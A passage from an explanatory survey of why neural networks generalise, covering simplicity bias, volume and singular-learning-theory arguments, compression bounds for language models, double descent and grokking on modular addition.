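All these results are for training without noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added it. They derived an equation for each mode under similar assumptions, with a fresh random batch at every step. For two weight matrices and error-free labels, the variance that the noise adds to a mode per unit of time is

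$$D(u)=8\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,(s-u)^2\,u^2$$

The noise is weak at the start, when the weights are small, and disappears at the end, when no error is left. It peaks at $u=s/2$, which is also where the mode grows fastest without noise. With four weight matrices, the peak comes at 60% of full strength. A burst of noise along a mode therefore indicates that the network is in the middle of learning it.

In the experiments, the target had modes of strength 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. SGD learned them in the same order as noiseless gradient descent, still with plateaus, but took longer on each mode. The equations predicted the speed poorly, since a simulation of the noisy process learned all the modes in about 30 units of time, while actual SGD needed about 200. SGD settled on the same strengths as gradient descent unless there was label noise, which kept the strengths fluctuating around the true values.

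Simon and colleagues, by contrast, list mini-batch noise among the factors that strengthen the preference for low rank, along with small starting weights, greater depth and weight decay. Noise changed the final solution in Pesme and colleagues' diagonal networks, where many solutions fitted the data perfectly. With unlimited fresh data, only one matrix fits, so noise can't change which solution training reaches. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments on convolutional networks and Transformers that also used fresh data. In these experiments, runs that switched from high to low noise partway through ended at the same solution as runs with low noise throughout.

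### The counterpart in kernel regression

In the lazy regime, training amounts to regression with the fixed neural tangent kernel, and errors shrink fastest along the kernel's components with the largest eigenvalues. The network also needs fewer examples to learn those components.

Suppose the target function is a sum of components, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of the kernel. If the regression fits $n$ examples exactly, a standard approximation for the fraction of component $k$ that it recovers, on average over training sets, is

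$$f_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},\qquad\text{with }\kappa\text{ chosen so that}\quad\sum_k f_k=n$$

The threshold $\kappa$ falls as the number of examples grows, and the regression recovers most of a component once $\kappa$ is well below that component's eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues follow the power law $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, the regression recovers about 98% of the first component and 31% of the tenth from ten examples. From a hundred examples, it recovers 98% of the tenth and 29% of the hundredth. Predictions of a lazy network's test error use calculations like these.

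For common architectures and evenly spread inputs, the components with large eigenvalues vary slowly as the input changes, and those with small eigenvalues oscillate quickly. A lazy network therefore needs few examples to learn broad trends but many to learn rapid variations. This preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias.

### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Ordinary networks often follow a similar order. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work by Kalimeris and co-authors, who compared networks during training with a linear classifier for the same task. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for most of what the networks had learned, and the networks relied on more complex functions only later. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites results in which networks learned low frequencies before high ones, and others in which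 SGD fitted increasingly complex descriptions of the data distribution.

These findings show that simplicity bias also occurs outside linear networks, but they do not confirm that a single mechanism causes it. Spectral bias can appear without plateaus, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham note that the same architecture can learn smoothly or in stages depending on its starting weights.

### Why the data must match the bias

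A preference for simple functions helps only if the true function is simple in the same sense. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the binary labels of six. The other two can be labeled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two right on average, whatever its bias. The "no free lunch" theorems generalize this example, showing that no learner beats another on average over all possible tasks. Kernel regression has a similar limit. The fractions of each component that it recovers from $n$ examples always add up to $n$, so a kernel that recovers more of some components must recover less of others.

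Natural data are far from a random choice among all possible tasks, partly because they are hierarchical. Suppose a network has to learn that canaries and salmon move while oaks and roses do not, that canaries fly while salmon do not, and that oaks have bark while roses do not, with each contrast coded as +1 and −1, and 0 for items it does not concern. The distinction between animals and plants involves all four items and has a strength of 2, while each finer distinction involves two items and has a strength of about 1.4. In a two-layer linear network with the same starting strength as before, the broad distinction reaches half size at a time of about 1.90, and the finer ones at about 2.56. Saxe and colleagues generated their test data from a similar tree with five levels, and compared this order to the way infants learn broad categories before narrow ones.

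Natural images also have power-law spectra. A few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation between images, and finer patterns account for progressively less. Both images and text have locality, meaning that nearby pixels or words depend on each other more than distant ones do. Convolutional networks build locality into their connections. If the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same random order, a fully connected network would learn about as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose the benefit of this design.

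When the broad patterns carry the real signal, learning them first also protects against errors in the data. Suppose the two-mode task has a third, spurious mode of strength 0.3, caused by chance errors in a small training set. This mode would reach half its final size only at about time 9.5. If training stops at time 5, the network has learned 96% of the weaker real mode and 6% of the spurious one. But it would also miss a real mode of strength 0.3, because the timing depends on a mode's strength, whether or not the mode is real.

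This partly explains the random-label experiment. True image labels depend considerably on strong, broad patterns, and what a network learns about these patterns carries over to new images. Random labels don't depend on such patterns, so the network can fit them only by adding up many weak details of individual images.

### Shortcuts

Simplicity bias does harm when a simple feature predicts the training labels but fails elsewhere. In experiments by Shah and co-authors, also described in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, either of two coordinates was enough to tell the classes apart. A single cut along the first separated them, while along the second they alternated in three slabs, which required two cuts. Networks relied on the single cut even when it left a narrower gap between the classes. Such a network can fail when the first coordinate becomes unreliable, even though the second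 would still give the right answer.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts when more data will move a network beyond a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per example unpredicted, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The better rule gives a shorter total only after 2,500 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

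By the same calculation, more examples of a similar kind will not help the network learn the longer rule if the shortcut predicts every training label perfectly, because the longer rule cannot predict those labels any better.

### Parity

Learning in stages requires simple functions that already explain part of the answer, which parity tasks lack. In a parity task, the input is a string of $n$ bits, and the label depends on whether an odd number of $k$ particular bits are 1. If $k$ is 3 and the bits are random, any rule that leaves out even one of the three relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance.

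With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible sets of three and almost 16 million sets of six. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports earlier findings that standard networks learn such tasks after about $n^{O(k)}$ steps, where the exponent grows in proportion to $k$, and that the improvement is sudden. Before the jump, the network gradually becomes more sensitive to the relevant bits, but the loss doesn't visibly change. The paper also describes work showing that Transformers' bias toward simple functions was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets on which the models failed.

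### No agreed measure of simplicity

Parity also shows why "simple" needs a definition. A program that checks whether a string contains an odd number of ones is very short, so parity is simple by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. But flipping any bit changes the answer, so parity is as complex as possible by sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* notes that researchers use several measures of simplicity that are not equivalent. Different papers use frequency, sensitivity, or the number of regions into which a network divides its inputs.

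Whether a network favours simple functions also depends on its architecture. *Sometimes less is more* mentions networks whose special activation functions make them favour complex functions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham allow for this by counting units of whatever architecture is in use, but then a function that is simple for one network may be complex for another. This risks circularity, because if "simple" just means easy for this network to learn, then networks learn simple functions first by definition.

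In deep linear networks, researchers can calculate the strengths of the modes from the data before training starts, then check the predicted order of learning. They can run the same test in kernel regression using eigenvalues. Nobody has a comparable list of strengths for a large language model, whose features change as it trains, so the theory cannot yet predict which skills the model will learn first.

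## Why the solutions that training finds tend to generalise

In a deep linear network, the preference for simple functions comes from the order in which training learns them. Another possible source is independent of the training method. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and if simple functions have more settings than complex ones, almost any search that stops at a good fit will tend to stop at a simple function. This is called the volume hypothesis, because it compares the volumes of parameter space that different functions occupy.

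### A counting example

Take a single unit with two input bits, which outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, the unit has 27 settings. Suppose the training data say that the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) both have the answer 0. Fifteen settings fit these data, and they disagree about the other two inputs:

| Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | Settings that fit the data |
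|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A learner that picked one of the fifteen settings at random would choose "always 0" 80% of the time, compared with 25% if it picked one of the four functions at random. This bias helps if the true function is "always 0" and hurts if it is one of the other three.

### From volume to test error

The same reasoning gives a bound on test error. Suppose a share $P$ of all parameter settings computes the right function. A network that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs gets $n$ random training examples right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. On average over training sets, the bad networks that still fit the data therefore fill at most a share $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of parameter space, while the right ones always fit. The right ones take up more space once

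$$n>\frac{\ln(1/P)}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose only one parameter setting in $2^{100}$ computes the right function, so $P = 2^{-100}$. About 6,900 training examples are then enough for the correct settings to fill as much of parameter space as the settings that fit every example but have an error of 1% or more. With 10,000 examples, the correct settings fill at least ten trillion times as much. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can generalise from few examples as long as $P$ is not too small.

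$P$ can stay fairly large in large networks because they have spare units. If a small network solves the task, a large one can copy it with some of its units and ignore the outputs of the rest, whose incoming weights can then take almost any value. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a theorem based on this idea for ReLU networks with continuous weights. The theorem applies to a learner that picks uniformly at random among all networks of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fit the data. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, the learner's error is at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $W=1{,}000$, $D=10$, $w=10$ and $d=3$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights.

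Nobody could run such a learner, and the guarantee still weakens as the network gets wider. It explains why extra width need not do much harm, but not why it often helps. Madhow and Wang also allow for corrupted labels, but when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, their bound is about that fraction times the width $W$. With a width of 100 and 1% of labels corrupted, the bound is about 1, so it guarantees nothing.

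### How closely SGD matches random sampling

If volume determines which function training finds, SGD should find each function about as often as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They identified each trained network's function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ different functions.

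Researchers trained a network a million times from random starting points, stopping each run when it fitted every training image, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each function would appear among randomly sampled networks that also fit the training images. Sampling those networks directly was infeasible, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly at infinite width.

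The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier reported a similar match for two variants of SGD, along with possible signs that they sometimes diverge from sampling.

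The match is less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ makes it seem, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. Two methods that make most of their errors on the same few images will therefore give similar probabilities to whole sets of answers. All the tasks had two classes and at most 100 test examples, and the probabilities for sampling came from an approximation for very wide networks.

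### Networks found by guessing

In *Loss landscape is all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew every weight of LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 parameters, uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until a draw fit the training set. The method works only for tiny datasets, and they used between 2 and 32 examples. With two classes, a random labelling matches all 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion tries.

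The guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as SGD. The same architecture could also fit the training examples while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. But the comparison with SGD used only networks with similar loss after rescaling their weights. Chiang and colleagues say SGD would have done far better without that matching.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had also started SGD from weights between −1 and 1, which are so large that the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network fits the data. Training then practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

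| Method | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8 |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3 |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the decisions of these ReLU networks. When SGD started from the guessed networks, it also improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted the data perfectly.

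Guessing achieved accuracy well above the 50% expected from chance, so the architecture favours useful functions. But SGD removed more than three quarters of the remaining errors. Wider networks did better with SGD and about the same with guessing, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and the same or worse with SGD, at least with so few examples. The pattern is different for matrix factorisation, where theorists have proved that guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

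The amount of data may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Mingard and colleagues. With 16 examples, many very different functions fit the data, so the optimiser can strongly affect which one training finds. With 10,000, even random sampling gets nearly everything right. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* also reports that eleven gradient methods and two methods without gradients all trained an image network that generalised far better than a linear model, which suggests that the choice of optimiser is not decisive.

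### Singular learning theory

Volume is hard to measure in a large network, partly because the parameters of a good solution can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how these degenerate directions affect learning.

The central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a solution, the volume of parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$ when $\epsilon$ gets smaller. The table shows this for four losses, each with two parameters that range from −1 to 1.

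| Loss | Share with loss below 0.0001 (%) | Share with loss below 0.000001 (%) | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 5.6 | 0.8 | 1/2, with a logarithmic correction |
| $w_1^4$ | 10 | 3.2 | 1/4 |

The first loss is an ordinary bowl, in which each parameter adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. In the second, $w_2$ has no effect, so the model effectively has one parameter. The third arises when a hidden unit should contribute nothing, which happens if either its incoming or its outgoing weight is zero. The fourth has no curvature at its minimum, so its Hessian there is the same as that of a completely flat loss. In general, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of parameters and can be far smaller. This is why *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues that "overparametrized"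 models aren't really overparametrised and that broad basins do not fully explain generalisation.

Unlike sharpness, $\lambda$ does not change when someone rescales a ReLU unit's weights without changing the function.

A Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by how well it explains the data, in proportion to $e^{-nL}$ if the prior is uniform and $L$ is the average log loss. Near a solution, settings keep most of their weight if their loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, and these fill a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$. The negative logarithm of the region's total weight, called its free energy, is therefore approximately

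$$F_n\approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

where $L$ is now the lowest loss in the region. The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and $\lambda=10$, while another has a loss of 0.49 and $\lambda=30$. The second saves 0.01 per example but pays an extra $20\log n$, so it wins only above about 19,800 examples. As in Marty and colleagues' compression calculation, more data justify a more complex solution. The theory also predicts the learner's average excess loss on new data, which is about $\lambda/n$ when the model can represent the truth.

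### Measuring the coefficient during training

The local learning coefficient applies this idea to one trained network. Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in 2023. A noisy sampler explores parameters near the trained ones, $w^*$, and the estimate depends on how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb E\big[L_n(w)\big]-L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

With 10,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.02, the estimate is about 22. If many directions are degenerate, the sampler can move a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

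*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland et al., 2024) applies this measure to small Transformers, one trained on text and others on linear regression problems given in the input. It divides training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off. In the language model, these stages lined up with changes in behaviour. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases, and later formed attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. The coefficient usually rose as the loss fell, but in some stages the coefficient decreased, which suggests that the network was becoming simpler.

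These results support the idea that changes in the geometry of the loss accompany changes in what the network computes. They do not test whether the free-energy formula explains those changes, because the formula compares Bayesian learners with different amounts of data, whereas the experiments followed networks over training time. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings, and the theory does not predict which solutions natural data will make degenerate.

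### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

Both the volume argument and the free-energy formula describe a learner that samples parameters in proportion to how well they fit. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would do this in the long run if its noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Real mini-batch noise varies with both location and direction. It vanishes where the network fits every example exactly, so SGD stops there, however small the surrounding region of good fits. Even with suitable noise, SGD would probably need far longer than any training run to visit regions in proportion to their volume, because the parameter space has millions of dimensions.

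SGD can approximate Bayesian sampling locally. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which first approaches a minimum and then bounces around it. With the right settings, the distribution of the parameters it visits approximates the Bayesian posterior. But this does little to explain why SGD ends up in one region of parameter space rather than a distant one, which matters most for generalisation.

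Another reply is that SGD does not have to sample accurately. If a function takes up a large volume of parameter space, training may also reach it from more starting points. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this by counting the outcomes of training from many random starts. This argument doesn't need mini-batch noise, so it also fits Geiping and colleagues' success with full-batch training. The claim about starting points remains an empirical one, limited to the networks tested so far.

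Peleg and Hein's results suggest that SGD differs from random sampling in a way that helps generalisation. SGD tended to find solutions whose decision boundaries lay further from the training examples, and this tendency grew with width. The order of learning in deep linear networks gives one reason why gradient training might favour simple solutions more strongly than their volume in parameter space alone would. The biases from gradient training and from volume can work together, and most experiments on real networks do not separate them.

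### Compression bounds

If a function fills a share $P$ of parameter space, naming it takes about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. Bounds based on compression use this connection without assuming that anybody samples networks at random. Before seeing the data, one fixes a code that gives short descriptions to some networks and long ones to others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $h$ with a description of $K(h)$ bits then satisfies

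$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a network trained on 50,000 examples compresses to 10,000 bits, its test error is at most 26 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. If its training error is zero, the counting argument gives a tighter bound, a test error of at most 14%. For a network with a million uncompressed 32-bit parameters, the first bound would be about 1,490 percentage points, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%.

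Unlike the capacity measures that failed in the random-label experiment, this bound depends on the network that training found. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all generally cannot be described in fewer bits, so the bound allows any test error, which is correct because random labels cannot be predicted from the images.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution over networks. They replace the description length with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this distribution is from a prior chosen before training. If the prior is uniform over the whole parameter space and the new distribution is uniform over a region that fills a share $P$ of it, the divergence is $\ln(1/P)$. A larger region of good networks therefore gives a tighter bound.

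### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues used compression to bound the generalization error of language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees better results than guessing. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 124 million parameters, but allowed only a small set of numbers to change. These numbers controlled random combinations of low-rank changes to the weights, so the trained model had a short description. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, because the loss would otherwise have no upper limit.

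The result guaranteed a loss of at most about 12 bits per token on new text, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An ordinary model of that size has a loss below 5 bits, so the bound was valid but very loose. In 2024, many of the same researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Llama 2 70B by treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point.

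In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied how bounds on the gap between training and test loss change when parameters and training data increase together. At a typical ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, storing each parameter in 4 bits takes 0.2 bits per token, whatever the model's size. But their bound also depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and on how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored in few bits. Both fell as models grew, so the bound fell too.

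For language models that see most of their text once, this gap is close to zero anyway, and the bound does not explain why the training loss is low. It also does not explain why training finds a compressible network, since one has to train and compress the network before calculating the bound. The bound applies only to data from the same source as the training data, so it does not guarantee good results on a different kind of task. A bound can also be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their data exactly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes about uniform convergence.

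### Double descent in a linear model

According to classical statistics, test error falls and then rises as a model gets more parameters, because the model eventually fits the noise. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that test error can fall again once the model has more than enough parameters to fit all its training data, and named this double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues soon found the same curve in image networks of increasing width, most clearly when some labels were wrong.

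It does not take a neural network to produce this curve. Consider regression on ten examples with the first $p$ of an unlimited list of features. When many fits are perfect, the learner takes the one with the smallest weights. In the approximation used earlier for kernel regression, $f_k$ is the fraction of component $k$ that the fit recovers, and the expected test error is

$$E=\frac{\sum_k(1-f_k)^2s_k+\sigma^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_k f_k^2}$$

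Here $s_k$ is the strength of component $k$ in the true function and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The numerator contains what the fit misses plus the noise, and the denominator shows how much the fit magnifies both. With $s_k=1/k^2$, kernel eigenvalues of $1/k^2$ and a noise variance of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Features used | Expected test error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
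| 8 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.32 |

With ten features, the formula gives an infinite error. Only one fit passes through all ten points, and it may need huge weights to match the noise. With more features, many fits pass through the points, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over many weak features, where it affects predictions less. The model with unlimited features fits every noisy label and still has lower test error than the best small model. A suitable penalty on large weights would remove most of the peak in error.

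### Is deep learning so mysterious?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also worked on the language-model bounds, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that double descent and the random-label results do not require a new theory of generalisation. His main idea is a soft inductive bias, which lets a model represent almost any function but favours simple ones, rather than limiting the model to a few functions. Such a model can fit random labels, but it will still find a simple rule when the data contain one.

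Wilson's examples include high-degree polynomials with a stronger penalty on higher powers. These can match noise exactly and still fit smooth curves to structured data. The compression bound covers this case because it depends on the description length of the learned function, not on how many functions the model could have learned. Theorists had such bounds well before modern deep learning. Wilson concedes that some features of deep networks are more distinctive, including how they learn representations, how well one design works across very different tasks, and how low-loss paths often connect separately trained solutions.

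Wilson's argument shows that a network can fit random labels and also generalise from real ones without contradiction. Simon and colleagues nevertheless maintain that networks optimise and generalise better than classical approaches can guarantee or explain. They also point out that networks build structured internal representations and show regularities across tasks and scales, and they think we will need to understand these before we can explain generalisation. Wilson's framework allows for a preference for simple functions, but it does not derive that preference from the architecture and the update rule, or predict which features a network will use.

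Wilson argues that larger models can be both more flexible and more strongly biased towards simple solutions. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when their parameters were guessed at random, so the stronger bias must have come from training. Even the narrowest network could generalise well after training on 400 examples. This shows that suitable parameters existed, but SGD did not find them from a handful of examples. Peleg and Hein leave open whether a different optimiser could.

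## What changes inside a network when it suddenly learns a rule

On some small tasks, a network generalises only long after it has fitted every training example. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described this effect, and named it grokking, in networks trained on small datasets generated by algorithms. Test accuracy could stay at the level of guessing well after the networks had overfitted, then rise to 100%. Networks trained on less data needed more training to generalise.

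### Grokking on modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 past a full turn. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on this task with 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and computed every gradient from the whole training set, so there was no mini-batch noise.

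The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. The same pattern appeared with other seeds, prime numbers and architectures. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

The team then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds:

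1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of numbers, represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ for some frequency $k$. It does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them combine the two angles, using the identity $\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$ and the matching one for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score that contains $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

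The network used five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. One frequency alone would separate the answers poorly. At $k=14$, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

These waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Researchers have found equally clear evidence that identifiable parts carry out identifiable steps in only a few other networks.

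Networks trained on related tasks learn related rules. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found what looked like a less orderly method, because they broke the weights down into waves suited to addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 repeat every six steps: 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 5 (the fifth power) by 6 (the third), one adds the exponents to get 8. The eighth power is the same as the second, which is 2.

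### Measures that changed before accuracy did

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, they defined two progress measures to check for it at every stage of training. Restricted loss is calculated from only the parts of the output that belong to the five frequencies, so it measures how well the rule works by itself. Excluded loss is calculated on the training data after removing those parts of the output, and it shows how well the network does without the rule.

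| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The rule formed gradually over thousands of epochs. During the middle phase, the network came to depend on it even for pairs it had memorised, though test loss did not improve. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the last phase, when the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the memorised answers disappeared. The memorising weights had presumably added errors to the scores for unseen pairs, keeping accuracy low until the rule outweighed them.

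### Why generalisation comes late

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the change. Weight decay penalises large weights even after a network fits its training data perfectly, and the trigonometric rule needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay and did not happen without any regularisation.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Memorising needs more total squared weight with each additional example, while a rule needs the same amount however many examples it covers. If memorising needed one unit per example and the rule needed 1,000 units, weight decay would favour the rule only above 1,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts a critical dataset size, and predicts that a network that has grokked will lose the rule if training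 continues on a dataset below that size.

Another explanation is that the network learns its features late. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes that the network first fits the data using the features it started with, called the lazy regime, and generalises only once those features change. Large starting weights make a network behave more like its linear approximation, which would explain why weight size seemed important in earlier studies. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had found that training loss is typically low for all large weights, while test loss is low only near a particular weight size. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks.

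These accounts overlap, since weight decay can also push a network out of the lazy regime, but neither covers every case. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalisation in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no hidden features to learn. The role of weight decay is also in dispute. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers can grok without it but reports no known regression task where that happens. The claim about regression is hard to reconcile with the lazy-to-rich paper's work on polynomial regression.

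The length of the delay doesn't show whether a model is learning features or using fixed ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ in both cases, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. It proposes checking instead whether the neural tangent kernel keeps becoming more aligned with the task after training accuracy peaks.

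Even the timing law is uncertain. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive

$$T_{\text{delay}}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

where the two norms measure the weights at memorisation and after grokking. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay, and their experiments, part of a set of 293 runs, fitted this closely. The derivation assumes that the network is nearly linear in its parameters, which their own sufficient condition does not guarantee at the size they used.

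*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports a sweep over 384 configurations of small fully connected networks, in which the time to generalise depended less strongly on weight decay. It scaled as $\lambda^{-0.64}$, so halving the weight decay lengthens the wait by only 56%. Part of the difference may come from the architecture, and Kataria also counted time from the start of training rather than from memorisation. The amount of data had more effect than any other setting. Doubling it cut the time about fourfold, while doubling the width cut it by a factor of only 1.2.

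Nanda and colleagues' settings show that the delay isn't just the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights. Decay alone would remove 0.1% of every weight per step, shrinking the weights about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. No network could keep fitting the data with weights that small, so the loss gradient must have been rebuilding the useful ones throughout.

### Is grokking a phase transition?

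Researchers often compare grokking to a phase transition such as freezing. A true phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, and in a finite system the change is more gradual. Physicists therefore test for a transition by measuring systems of several sizes and checking whether the change gets sharper with size in a particular way.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition. They used the prime $p$, the number of hours on the clock, as the size of the system. They kept the network fixed, varied the share of pairs used for training, and trained 50 seeds for each setting. They then measured the ratio of the variation in the hidden activations along the five strongest directions to the variation along the rest. This ratio rises when a few orderly waves replace a diffuse pattern.

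The rise became sharper as $p$ grew. The team also computed a statistic that describes the spread of the ratio $m$ across seeds, known in physics as a Binder cumulant:

$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

Near a true transition, curves of this statistic for different system sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed at a training share of about 39%, and at about 42% in a finer sweep with primes up to 397. The largest variance across seeds also kept growing with $p$, instead of levelling off as it would in a smooth change. The finer sweep strengthened this result but gave conflicting evidence about whether the transition is continuous or, like freezing, discontinuous.

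Bi and colleagues measured the networks after training had settled, so their result is about how much data a network needs, not how abruptly one network changes during training. The rule could still form gradually. A sharp threshold in the amount of data would also fit the idea of a critical dataset size, but the test ruled out only one simple form of smooth change, over a limited range of sizes.

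### Induction heads

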